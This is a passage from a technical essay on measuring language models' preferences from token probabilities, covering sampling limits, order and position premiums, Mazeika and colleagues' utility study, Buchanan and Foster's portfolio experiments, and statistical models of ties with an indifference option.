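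Twenty answers are enough to identify a clear favourite but not to measure how strong the preference is. An option with a true probability of 0.95 wins all 20 samples 36% of the time, because 0.95 to the power of 20 is 0.36. Many other probabilities could produce the same result:

| True probability of A | Log-odds gap | Chance that A wins all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 36% |
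| 0.99 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 98% |

If B has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n samples is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if B never appears, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. After 20 samples the limit is roughly 0.15, which means the log-odds gap could be anything above about 1.7. Showing that p is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 samples without a single B.

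Analysts often add 0.5 to each count to avoid an infinite gap. A result of 20 to 0 then gives a gap of log(20.5 / 0.5) = 3.7, while 100 to 0 gives 5.3. The two gaps differ only because of the number of questions asked.

Fitting one equation to many pairs partly solves this problem. Buchanan and Foster combined 400 pairs of portfolios, in both orders, with 20 answers each. Close choices contribute most to such a fit, since the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p). One answer at p = 0.50 gives about as much information as 25 answers at p = 0.99. The fitted equation then predicts the gaps for the lopsided pairs, but those predictions depend on the assumed utility equation and the logistic curve.

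Sampling settings also affect the estimates. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.98, a model that gives A a probability of 0.985 and B 0.015 never writes B. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 for this reason. A user in the forum thread on GPT-5.2 claims that OpenAI previously accepted only 0.98 and may still be applying it without saying so. If so, estimates of large gaps from those models' answers would be too high.

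### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before it names an option. By the time it reaches the letter, the text before it has usually settled the choice, and the letter gets a probability close to 1. That number shows how firmly the letter follows from one particular chain. The probability that the model chooses A is an average over all the chains it might have written:

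P(A) = Σ P(chain) × P(A | chain)

Suppose seven out of ten chains end in A and three in B, each with a probability of 0.99. The average probability of A is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10, or 0.70. Any single chain would give a log-odds gap of 4.6 in one direction or the other, but the averaged probability gives a gap of only 0.8. Averaging the ten gaps and then converting the result to a probability would give 0.86 instead of 0.70.

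Counting the final letters would also have given 0.70. Access to token probabilities therefore adds little when a model reasons before answering, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of chains. With seven As in ten chains, a 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from 0.35 to 0.93. This includes 0.5, so it doesn't establish that the model prefers A. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 chains.

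Averaging over reasoning chains removes the chance differences between them but not a bias they share. *Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) averaged the answer probabilities over ten short chains per question in an early experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The base rates of the answer letters explained 93% of the variation in the model's choices with reasoning and 68% without it.

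Reasoning also weakens the link between softmax and the random utility model. After averaging over chains, the log-odds no longer correspond to a single pair of logits, so the logistic curve becomes an assumption about the model's choices, as it is for people's. Buchanan and Foster restrict their claims to the preference a model shows before it reasons, and leave open whether reasoning changes it.

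### How temperature and training change the sharpness

Two models can rank the options identically but differ in sharpness, which is how much probability they concentrate on the top option. One cause is the temperature, T, and a researcher who controls it can undo its effect by multiplying the log-odds gap by T. Training can have a similar effect, but it changes the logits themselves, so no known setting reverses it.

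Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choice odds implied by a target degree of risk aversion. For one target, the scale factor rose about 18-fold, from 0.039 to 0.719 logits per percentage point of return. The fitted equations imply that the probability of choosing the riskier portfolio in the opening example rose from 0.53 to 0.97, although its advantage in utility grew by only about 60%.

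This training was designed to produce particular odds. It shows that training can sharpen choices far more than it changes the underlying trade-off. Ordinary post-training of a chat model doesn't aim for particular odds, so how much it sharpens choices would have to be measured separately, by asking a model the same questions before and after each stage of its training.

Fei and colleagues estimate the sharpness of each of 189 finished models, a number that multiplies all of the model's log-odds gaps. A sharpness of 5, for example, would turn a probability of 0.60 into 0.88. They attribute differences in sharpness to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rather than to knowledge. They can separate sharpness from ability because all the models answer the same questions and their equation assumes that the models differ in ability along a single scale. Applying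 the same method to preferences would require assuming that models' values also differ along a single scale, which is much less plausible.

A model can concentrate its probability on a few answers even when the prompt calls for an even spread. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about chance events, such as rolling a fair six-sided die. Both models always named a possible outcome, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the true chances. The study is small and tested chance events rather than preferences, but it gives a reason to doubt that a model with no preference between two portfolios would automatically split its probability evenly between them.

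## Order effects: a bias to subtract or a sign of indifference

A language model that always answers A, whichever option A stands for, may be biased towards the letter. Or it may have no preference between the options and default to one letter because the question doesn't allow a tie. A researcher should subtract the effect in the first case and record indifference in the second. Each explanation corresponds to a simple model of the log-odds gap, and logits can distinguish the two when the answers look the same.

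### A premium that adds to the gap

In the additive model, one letter or position has an advantage of b logits, the position premium, on top of the gap that the options themselves would produce. Let d be that underlying gap, counted in favour of the option with the higher utility. When this option is labelled A, the letter A leads B by d + b. In the mirrored presentation the option is labelled B, and A leads by −d + b. Half the difference between the two leads is

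[(d + b) − (−d + b)] / 2 = d

and half their sum is b.

Suppose the true gap is 1 and the premium is 2. When the preferred option is labeled A, it leads by 3 and has a probability of 0.953. When it is labeled B, it trails by 1 and has a probability of 0.269, so anyone who asked only in this order would conclude that the model prefers the other option. A leads by 3 in the first order and by 1 in the second, and half the difference between those leads is the true gap of 1.

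Buchanan and Foster apply this correction to every pair of portfolios whose logits they can read. For the closed models, they add a constant to the logistic equation to absorb the average advantage of the letter A. The constant removes this premium only if the premium is the same for all pairs. The mirrored correction requires only that the premium be the same in both presentations of a pair, so it can differ between pairs.

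A single pair can't show whether that last condition holds. Two presentations give two numbers, and the additive model has two unknowns, so some d and b will always fit. Suppose the true gap is 1, but the premium is 3 when the better option comes first and 2 when it comes second. The letter A then leads by 4 in the first order and by 1 in the second. Half the difference is 1.5, which is 50% too high. A model with a true gap of 1.5 and a constant premium of 2.5 would produce the same two numbers.

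### Why averaging the probabilities distorts the distances

Researchers often average an option's probability over the two orders instead of working with the log-odds gaps. In the example with a gap of 1 and a premium of 2, the average of 0.953 and 0.269 is 0.611, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45, less than half the true gap.

The same problem arises with LLM judges, language models that pick the better of two answers to a question. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the additive model to such judges in *DIAL*. Each judge k has its own order effect b_k and a score s for each system it compares. The log-odds of choosing system i over system j are s_i − s_j + b_k when i's answer comes first, and s_i − s_j − b_k when it comes second. They conclude that if b_k is not zero, the probabilities averaged over both orders generally don't fit any single set of scores on the logistic curve.

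The algebra shows why. For a true gap d and a premium b, averaging the two probabilities gives a gap of

d + log[(e^d + cosh b) / (1 + e^d cosh b)]

where cosh b is the average of e^b and e^(−b). The second term is negative whenever d is positive and b is not zero, so averaging always makes the gap look smaller. It doesn't shrink all gaps by the same proportion, however. With a premium of 2, a very small gap shrinks to 42% of its true size, while a very large one loses about 1.3 logits.

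Suppose a model values option x one logit more than y, and y one logit more than z, again with a premium of 2. The averaged probabilities give gaps of 0.45 between x and y, 0.45 between y and z, and 1.05 between x and z. The first two gaps add up to 0.90, not 1.05, so no single set of scores fits all three comparisons. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the model has no consistent utilities, although its utilities are additive.

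The distortion is much worse when the premium is large. The table gives the average probability of the preferred option over both orders:

| True gap | No premium | Premium of 2 | Premium of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.611 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.741 | 0.509 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.939 | 0.560 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.940 |

The preferred option's averaged probability stays above one half in every row, so exact averages would still give the right ranking. But with a premium of 6, the average stays close to one half until the true gap is almost as large as the premium, so a model with clear preferences would look indifferent over a wide range of options.

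If the premium is the same for all pairs, a researcher doesn't need to ask every question in both orders. Take three comparisons in which x comes before y, y before z, and z before x. If we add up the first option's lead in each, the utilities cancel and three times the premium remains. Cai and colleagues prove a general version that covers designs that show every pair in only one order.

They also collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, with every comparison in both orders, and used the scores to predict human preferences between chatbots. When they used data with only 5% of the presentations swapped, a fit that ignored order predicted the human choices markedly worse, while fits with an order effect for each judge remained stable. Including an order effect therefore helps correct for a lopsided design. The result doesn't establish that each judge's premium is the same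 for every pair, since a correction that is right on average could produce the same improvement.

### A fixed letter for close options

In the threshold model, position has no influence when the options differ enough in utility. If the difference falls below some threshold, the language model treats the options as equal and gives a fixed answer, such as A. That answer then indicates a tie, and the probability of one half obtained by averaging over both orders is correct.

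The two models make the same kind of prediction about answers. In both, the model picks the better option in both orders when the utility difference is large, and repeats the same letter when it is small. The logits differ, as half the sum and half the difference of A's two leads show:

| Options | Quantity | Additive model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | Half the sum | b | 0 |
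| Far apart | Half the difference | d | d |
| Close | Half the sum | b | b |
| Close | Half the difference | d | 0 |

A researcher who has the logits can therefore plot half the sum against half the difference for many pairs. The plot is flat if the model has a constant bias toward one letter, and peaks where half the difference is near zero if the model defaults to one letter only when it is indifferent.

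Half the difference is also a sensible measure of preference strength under both models, because it recovers the utility gap if the premium is additive and gives zero for pairs that the language model treats as tied. Averaged probabilities give the right gaps only under the threshold model.

### How Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities

The best-known defence of the indifference interpretation is in a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of them. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, then swapped the options and asked again. They combined the answers from both orders into one probability for each pair.

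They fitted Thurstone's model to these probabilities, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. The mean is the outcome's utility. An algorithm chose which pairs to ask about next, since 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs.

The fitted utilities predicted the winners of held-out comparisons more accurately in larger models, and fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle in the largest ones. Both results are more about which option a model prefers than how strongly it prefers it, because the accuracy test scores only whether the utilities predict the right winner.

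Lotteries provide a more direct test of the distances between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of forced choices to estimate a utility for prospects such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The average error was smaller for more capable models. This was also true for lotteries with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, which they compared with the utilities of individual candidates winning. Across models, the error in this second test correlated at −0.68 with MMLU scores.

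A ranking alone would give no reason to expect such agreement, so the check is some evidence that the distances between utilities are meaningful. It is weaker evidence about the correction for order, for two reasons. If two prizes have similar utilities, any lottery that the model ranks between them must have a utility close to their average. The lottery's utility also comes from the same order-averaged answers as the prizes' utilities.

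The treatment of close options matters most for the study's exchange rates. To find how many lives in one country GPT-4o values as much as one life in another, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a log N + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants. They then solved for the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An exchange rate is a point of indifference, so it lies among the close comparisons where position has the most influence.

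### The argument that "always A" means indifference

When Mazeika and colleagues published their paper, critics pointed to cases in which a model's answer depended more on an outcome's position than on its content. They accepted that presenting each pair in both orders kept this from favouring one outcome over the other, but argued that the underlying preferences must be weak, or that the method was measuring something else. The researchers replied in an added appendix that models use order effects to convey indifference when they have to choose.

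Their first piece of evidence is the direction of the effect. In pairs where a model had no clear favourite across the two orders, GPT-4o tended towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended strongly towards B. Each model had its own habitual letter, as we would expect if the letter served as a placeholder.

They also compared utility fits with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons across a wide range of models. When a model chooses the option labelled A in both orders, averaging counts this as a 50–50 split. They argue that this would improve the fit much less if the models were not indifferent in such cases.

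The third piece of evidence is GPT-4o's choice between money and a car. At $1,000, it took the car in both orders. At $3,000, it always answered A, and at $10,000, it took the money. The model responded sensibly to the amount offered, and its answer depended on the letter only at the middle amount.

All of this also fits the additive model. A premium belongs to a letter, so it should push all the close pairs in the same direction. Averaging removes most of the influence of a premium on which option comes out ahead, so it should improve the predicted winners whether or not the model is indifferent. The car example needs only a few invented numbers. Suppose GPT-4o gives the letter A a premium of 2 logits, and its underlying gap in favour of the money is −3 at $1,000, 0.5 at $3,000 and 3.5 at $10,000:

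| Money on offer | A's lead with the money as A | A's lead with the car as A | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −1 | 5 | Car, car |
| $3,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Money, car |
| $10,000 | 5.5 | −1.5 | Money, money |

This imaginary model's most likely answers match all six that Mazeika and colleagues report, yet it slightly prefers $3,000 to the car, so its real point of indifference is a little below $3,000. From the answers alone, we know only that this point lies between $1,000 and $10,000. With the logits, a researcher could find it by varying the amount until the two leads are equal.

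A better test would fit two models to the same answers from both orders, one with an explicit premium and one with a threshold, and see which better predicts the answers in each order separately. The comparison in the appendix shows only that accounting for order is better than ignoring it. Another approach is to offer a neutral answer, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell did when they re-examined the comparisons between countries.

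A Thurstonian fit handles large order effects badly, although defenders of the study have also argued that order effects need no special treatment because they are one of many sources of variance the fit already allows for. Mixing the two orders adds a fixed premium b to the gap half the time and subtracts it the other half. A normal curve can still fit the probabilities well enough if b is small compared with the rest of the noise. If b is large, the probabilities stay near one half and then rise steeply, as in the column for a premium of 6, and a single normal curve with constant noise fits that pattern badly.

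### A preference that sampled answers miss

A large premium can almost completely hide a real preference from anyone who sees only sampled answers. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the premium for the letter A is 6. When the preferred option is labeled A, the letter A leads by 7 and has a probability of 0.9991. When the preferred option is labeled B, A still leads by 5 and has a probability of 0.9933.

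A researcher who asks ten times in each order has a 93% chance of seeing twenty As. Averaging the two orders then gives an exact tie, as it would for an indifferent model. But A's logit leads in the two orders are 7 and 5, and half their difference is 1, so without the premium the model would choose its preferred option 73% of the time.

Enough samples would reveal the difference, because the model answers B about seven times in a thousand when the preferred option is B and about once in a thousand when it is A. But the researcher would need roughly 1,250 answers in each order before the estimated gap was twice its standard error. For closed models that return no token probabilities, "always A" could therefore mean either indifference or a moderate preference.

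With logits, a researcher can make the reverse mistake and read a preference into a meaningless difference. Suppose A leads by 7.1 in one order and 6.9 in the other. Half the difference is 0.1, and repeating the measurement gives nearly the same value because the model's calculation is deterministic apart from small numerical variations. Measuring more precisely therefore can't show whether the difference is a slight preference or an accident of wording. To count as a preference, it would have to keep the same sign when the researcher rephrases the question.

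### Identical options under two labels

The cleanest way to test how a model handles a tie is to offer it two identical options. Buchanan and Foster built 170 portfolios by combining 17 expected returns, from 2 to 18%, with ten standard deviations, from 10 to 55%, and offered each portfolio against an exact copy of itself. The two options have equal utility by construction, so any gap between the probabilities of the two letters comes from position or label.

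They summarise the result in what they call the reflexivity index:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

An index of 1 means that both letters are equally likely, and 0 means that one letter gets all the probability. After renormalising, the index is simply twice the probability of the less likely letter. The twelve models, which Buchanan and Foster ran without extended reasoning in June 2026, had averages between 0.000 and 0.836:

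| Model | Reflexivity index |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 |

The smaller Llama model came closest to an even split, averaging about 58 to 42. Nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of their probability on one letter. For GPT-4o, the less likely letter appeared in about one answer in 220.

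These results support one half of the indifference argument. When there is no reason to prefer either option, most models consistently choose the same letter, and GPT-4o, the main example of Mazeika and colleagues, almost always does. The other half is the inference that a model is indifferent if it chooses the same letter when the options are swapped. This inference is valid only if position has no comparable influence when the options differ.

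### Whether the premium persists when the options differ

Position can decide the choice even when the portfolios differ, as the share of repeated positions in close comparisons already showed. Buchanan and Foster state in their main text that position bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same and therefore has no economic consequences, but their appendix contradicts this. There they describe the premium as present in the logits throughout, but visible in the answers only when the preference is weak.

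After the mirrored correction, the average gap due to content was 6.1 logits when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 4.2 when the model had to trade one against the other, and 1.8 when the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility. A premium of one or two logits would rarely change the answer in the first group but often would in the third. A threshold would produce a similar pattern, so distinguishing the two requires comparing the size of the premium across pairs.

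For identical portfolios, the index R corresponds to a gap of log(2/R − 1) between the letters. For portfolios that differ, half the sum of A's two leads gives the premium, and Buchanan and Foster report its average for two sets of pairs. They chose the first set to make the estimates of risk aversion as precise as possible, and drew the second at random:

| Model | Gap for identical portfolios | Average premium, selected pairs | Average premium, random pairs |
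|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | over 10 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 7.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 4.9 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A positive premium favours A, the first option, and a negative one favours B. The first column has no sign because the index measures only the size of the imbalance. That column comes from an average of R over 170 portfolios, which can understate the gap but not overstate it. Premiums of opposite sign could partly cancel in the other two columns, so the comparison is approximate.

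A constant premium would be the same size in all three columns. In five of the seven models, the gap for identical portfolios is at least three times the average premium for different ones. These models favor one letter much more strongly when the options are the same, as the threshold model predicts. Gemma 2 is an exception, since its premium is larger when the portfolios differ.

The threshold model also predicts that the premium vanishes when the two options in a pair are far apart. Buchanan and Foster sorted the random pairs into thirds by how difficult the choice should be. In the larger Llama model, the premium was nearly constant, averaging 0.56 logits and differing by only 0.07 between thirds. In the larger Qwen model, it averaged 1.6 logits and differed by 0.61, so it must have averaged more than one logit even in the third where it was smallest. In both Gemma models, the premium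 differed between thirds by more than its overall average, so it depended heavily on the pair.

Neither account is therefore right on its own. Most of these seven models have a premium for one letter that affects ordinary comparisons, and they also tend to settle on one letter when the options are identical. A model that picks the same letter in both orders may be indifferent, or it may have a modest preference that is smaller than the premium.

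Researchers shouldn't estimate the premium once and subtract it everywhere, because it can vary between sets of pairs. For the smaller Qwen model, the premium averaged 0.3 logits in favour of A on the selected pairs, but between 0.9 and 1.1 logits in favour of B in ten random draws from the same grid of portfolios. Subtracting the selected pairs' average from the random draws would make the bias worse. The mirrored correction avoids this problem because it removes the premium separately for each pair.

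### How much return a position is worth

The size of a premium in logits says little about how much it distorts a model's choices, because the scale factor differs so much between models. Dividing the premium by the scale factor converts it into percentage points of return. On the selected pairs, the letter A is worth as much as these amounts of extra return:

| Model | Premium in logits | Equivalent return, in percentage points |
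|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | −0.57 | −0.4 |

The smaller Llama model had the smallest premium in logits and came closest to treating identical portfolios equally, but position affected its trade-offs more than any other model's. Adding 4.5 points to option B's expected return would only just offset the advantage of being option A. Gemma 4 put almost all its probability on one letter when the portfolios were identical, but its average premium in ordinary comparisons was worth less than half a point. Ranking models by their index for identical options would therefore poorly predict how much order affects their other answers.

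### Rewording, reasoning and training

If a model had learned to use a fixed letter to signal indifference, we might expect it to do so however the question is worded. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test with identical portfolios using two other prompts. One listed the figures in a compact form, and the other replaced "You have two options" with "You are comparing two annual financial portfolios" and made similar small changes.

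The large Qwen model and Gemma 4 remained near zero under all three prompts, so their behaviour is at least consistent with a stable sign of indifference. Other models changed a great deal. The compact prompt raised Ministral's index from 0.09 to 0.72, so it went from almost always choosing the same letter to moderately favouring one. The reworded sentences lowered Gemma 2's index from 0.80 to 0.17 and the smaller Llama model's from 0.84 to 0.40. The portfolios were still identical, so the models' indifference can't have changed with the wording. For these models, how strongly they favour a letter is a poor measure of how close the options are to a tie.

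Asking for reasoning did not remove the premium either. Buchanan and Foster asked four models for an explanation before the final choice and estimated the premium again. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in the smaller Llama model, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral, and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In the smaller Qwen model, it changed from 0.30 in favour of A to 1.14 in favour of B. Reasoning also raised the scale factor, which accounts for only part of the increase. In units of return, the Llama model's premium rose from 4.5 to about 14 percentage points.

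Training can change how a model handles a tie. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama model towards a chosen degree of risk aversion, they added penalties for favouring one letter when the portfolios were identical and for gaps that did not reverse when the options were swapped. The index for identical portfolios rose from 0.836 to 0.987 for one target and 0.994 for the other. The model trained towards the second target had an average premium of −0.004 logits, too small to distinguish from zero. Both models still had to answer A or B, so a tie appeared as almost equal probabilities for the two letters.

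## Letting the model say it is indifferent

A model may answer A in both orders only because the prompt gives it no way to express indifference. Researchers can check this by listing a third option after portfolios A and B, such as "C: I have no preference between them", and reading three choice-token probabilities instead of two. The wording and position of the third option affect what its probability measures.

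### Wording, label and position

The answers "equal", "no preference" and "it depends" fit different cases. If a model values two portfolios equally, both "equal" and "no preference" are true, but if it can't rank them at all, only "no preference" is true. "It depends" fits a question that leaves out something important, such as the investor's age. "No preference" therefore covers the most cases, but the researcher learns the least from it about which case applies.

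Mahajan and colleagues used five prompts to ask models to compare values such as privacy and truthfulness. In one prompt, option C was "They should be weighted equally" and option D was "It depends / I cannot decide". More context might resolve "It depends" but not "I cannot decide".

All five prompts put these answers last, under the letters C and D, so a model biased towards the last option would appear to treat every question as context-dependent. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, "No preference" was the middle rating on a five-point scale, so a bias towards the middle would have looked like impartiality. A balanced design tests the indifference option in first, second and third place, with the other two options in both orders each time, which takes six prompts per pair.

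The prefilled opening "I choose Option" leads naturally to A or B but less naturally to a line that declines to choose, so "My answer is" may be fairer. Any third line can also shift the odds between the first two, as a worse third asset did in Buchanan and Foster's portfolios. A control prompt with an irrelevant third line would show how large that shift is.

### Two models of ties

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. Roger Davidson (not the Davidson who worked with Marschak) published another in 1970.

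Rao and Kupper assume that a judge notices a difference only if it is large enough. The judge's impression is the true gap d plus logistic noise. An impression above a threshold τ produces the answer A, one below −τ produces B, and anything in between produces a tie:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − τ)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + τ))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

A threshold explains why ties need not be transitive. Luce's example was a row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. A drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart but can easily tell the first from the last. Similarly, a model could be indifferent between x and y and between y and z, yet prefer x to z.

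Davidson's model has no threshold. If the options have strengths v_A and v_B, as in Luce's rule, the three answers have probabilities in the proportions

v_A : v_B : ν√(v_A v_B)

where the tie parameter ν sets how common ties are. With d = log(v_A / v_B), this becomes

P(A) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(B) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

For a gap of 1 and a tie parameter of 1, the numerators are 1.65 for A, 0.61 for B and 1 for the tie. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31.

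The models disagree about how quickly ties disappear as the gap grows. The table sets ν to 1 and τ to 0.69, so that both models give ties one third of the answers when the options are equally good:

| Gap | Share of ties, Davidson | Share of ties, Rao and Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.004 |

The two models also differ on the decisive answers, those that name A or B. In Davidson's model the ratio of P(A) to P(B) is e^d, so a researcher can drop the ties and still recover the gap d. In Rao and Kupper's model, a gap of 1 gives A a probability of 0.576 and B 0.155. The log of their ratio is 1.31, so dropping the ties would overstate the preference by 31%. A researcher who drops the ties and uses the log-odds as the gap is therefore assuming something close to Davidson's model.

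### A softmax over three labels

Let u_A, u_B and u_C be the logits of the three labels at temperature 1, with C as the indifference option, and let m be the midpoint (u_A + u_B) / 2. Subtracting m from all three logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The logits become d/2 for A, −d/2 for B and u_C − m for C, so

P(A) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + e^(u_C − m))

This is Davidson's formula with ν = e^(u_C − m). Any three probabilities from a single question fit it for some d and ν, so it can be tested only across questions. The formula requires ν to be the same for every pair, so the logit of the indifference option must stay at a constant distance from the midpoint of the other two logits.

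Researchers can test this by computing ν = P(C) / √(P(A) P(B)) for each pair and plotting log ν against the size of the gap. Davidson's model predicts a flat line. If the language model chooses the indifference option mainly when the gap is small, the line should fall as the gap grows. Under Rao and Kupper's model, with the threshold used in the table, log ν drops from 0 for equal options to −1.3 at a gap of 4.

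The tie parameter ν may also differ between topics, in which case the share of neutral answers is a poor guide to how close two options are. Suppose a model has a gap of 3 between two options, enough to choose the better one 95% of the time in a forced choice. With that same gap, it gives the neutral answer 18% of the time if ν is 1 for that topic and 99.5% of the time if ν is 1,000.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, makes the problem worse. The model then gives the neutral answer whenever log ν is larger than half the gap. With ν = 20, it would give the neutral answer for every gap below 6, even though a forced choice would favour one option with a probability of more than 0.99 when the gap is just below 6.

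### Fewer reversals with the same premium

A reversal occurs when a model gives the same letter in both orders and so chooses a different option each time. An indifference option can make reversals rarer without reducing the position premium, because the model chooses indifference for close pairs, where the premium would otherwise decide the answer.

A position term fits easily into these models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds one to a Bradley-Terry model of LLM judges and estimates it together with the quality of the answers. With three labels, a premium of b changes A's logit relative to the midpoint from d/2 to (d + b)/2, and B's to −(d + b)/2. Suppose b is 2, log ν is 1.5, and the model always writes its most likely letter. The table gives its answers with the preferred option labelled A, then with that option labelled B:

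| True gap | Forced choice | With an indifference option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, A | Neutral, neutral |
| 1.5 | A, A | A, neutral |
| 3 | A, B | A, neutral |
| 6 | A, B | A, B |

The forced choice produces two reversals in four pairs and the three-answer prompt produces none, although the order premium is 2 logits throughout. With three answers, order still affects two of the pairs, where the model prefers an option in one order and is neutral in the other. One of these pairs had a consistent answer in the forced choice, so its answer depends on order only when the model can say it is indifferent.

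A study that offers an indifference option should report the reversal rate both among all pairs and among decisive pairs, where the model answers A or B in both orders. Suppose a model reverses on 300 of 1,000 pairs in a forced choice. With an indifference option, it answers A or B in both orders for only 400 pairs and reverses on 60 of them. The reversal rate among all pairs falls from 30% to 6%, but the rate among decisive pairs is 15%.

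The 15% isn't directly comparable with the original 30% either, since the 400 remaining pairs are probably the ones with the largest gaps. The researcher should count how many of the same 400 pairs the model reversed on in the forced choice. If it was also 60, the new option only removed the difficult pairs from the count. If it was 150, the option also changed how the model answers when it still prefers one item to the other.

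Token probabilities allow a sharper test, because the premium remains measurable when the neutral answer is the most likely one. Suppose a model compares two identical portfolios in a forced choice and gives A 0.95 and B 0.05, a premium of 2.9 logits. With an indifference option, it gives the neutral answer 0.90. The remaining 0.10 could divide in different ways:

| What the letter A was doing | P(A) | P(B) | P(neutral) | Premium |
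|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in for a tie | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Attracting probability regardless of ties | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 2.9 |

If positional answers express indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues claim, we should see the result in the first row. The most likely answer is neutral in both rows, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would count either result as a success. Sampling 100 answers could distinguish them, since the first row should give about five Bs and the second usually none or one.

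### GPT-4o and the value of lives

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. The best-known result with an indifference option comes from *Randomness, Not Representation*, which revisited this finding with the same eleven countries. The model had to rate its preference between saving one person from country A and saving one from country B, on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The scale had either five points, with a midpoint for indifference, or four points and no midpoint.

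The experiment used GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, as in the original study, and presented every pair three times in each order. Eleven countries form 55 pairs, which makes 330 ratings on each scale. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so every country scored 0.50.

The experiment did not test order effects. The analysis averaged each country's ratings over both positions, so a constant bias towards A would cancel out and can't have created the hierarchy. The size of such a bias can't be calculated from these averages. GPT-4o gave no decisive answers on the five-point scale, so measuring an order effect there would require token probabilities.

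Some of the hierarchy could be due to chance. Each country's score is the average of 60 ratings. If GPT-4o had picked at random between the two mild answers, which count as one third and two thirds, the scores would have a standard error of about 0.02. Chance alone could then produce differences of a few hundredths between countries, but larger ones would need another explanation.

Unanimous neutral ratings also tell us little about how strong the underlying preference could be. All 330 ratings were neutral, so the average chance of a decisive rating was probably below 1%. That chance is also below 1% in the earlier example with a tie parameter of 1,000, where the forced-choice preference is 95%. Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently indicates equal valuation when it can. The data support this as a description of its answers, but a model could give the same answers while leaning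 strongly towards one country whenever it has to choose.

Another of their experiments suggests that a midpoint doesn't always matter this much. Five models rated job applicants' cover letters on four-, five- and six-point scales. Only the five-point scale had a neutral midpoint, yet average ratings differed little across the three, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1. But "neutral" meant something different in this experiment, because each rating concerned the chance of selecting a single applicant.

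### Neutral answers in 24 models

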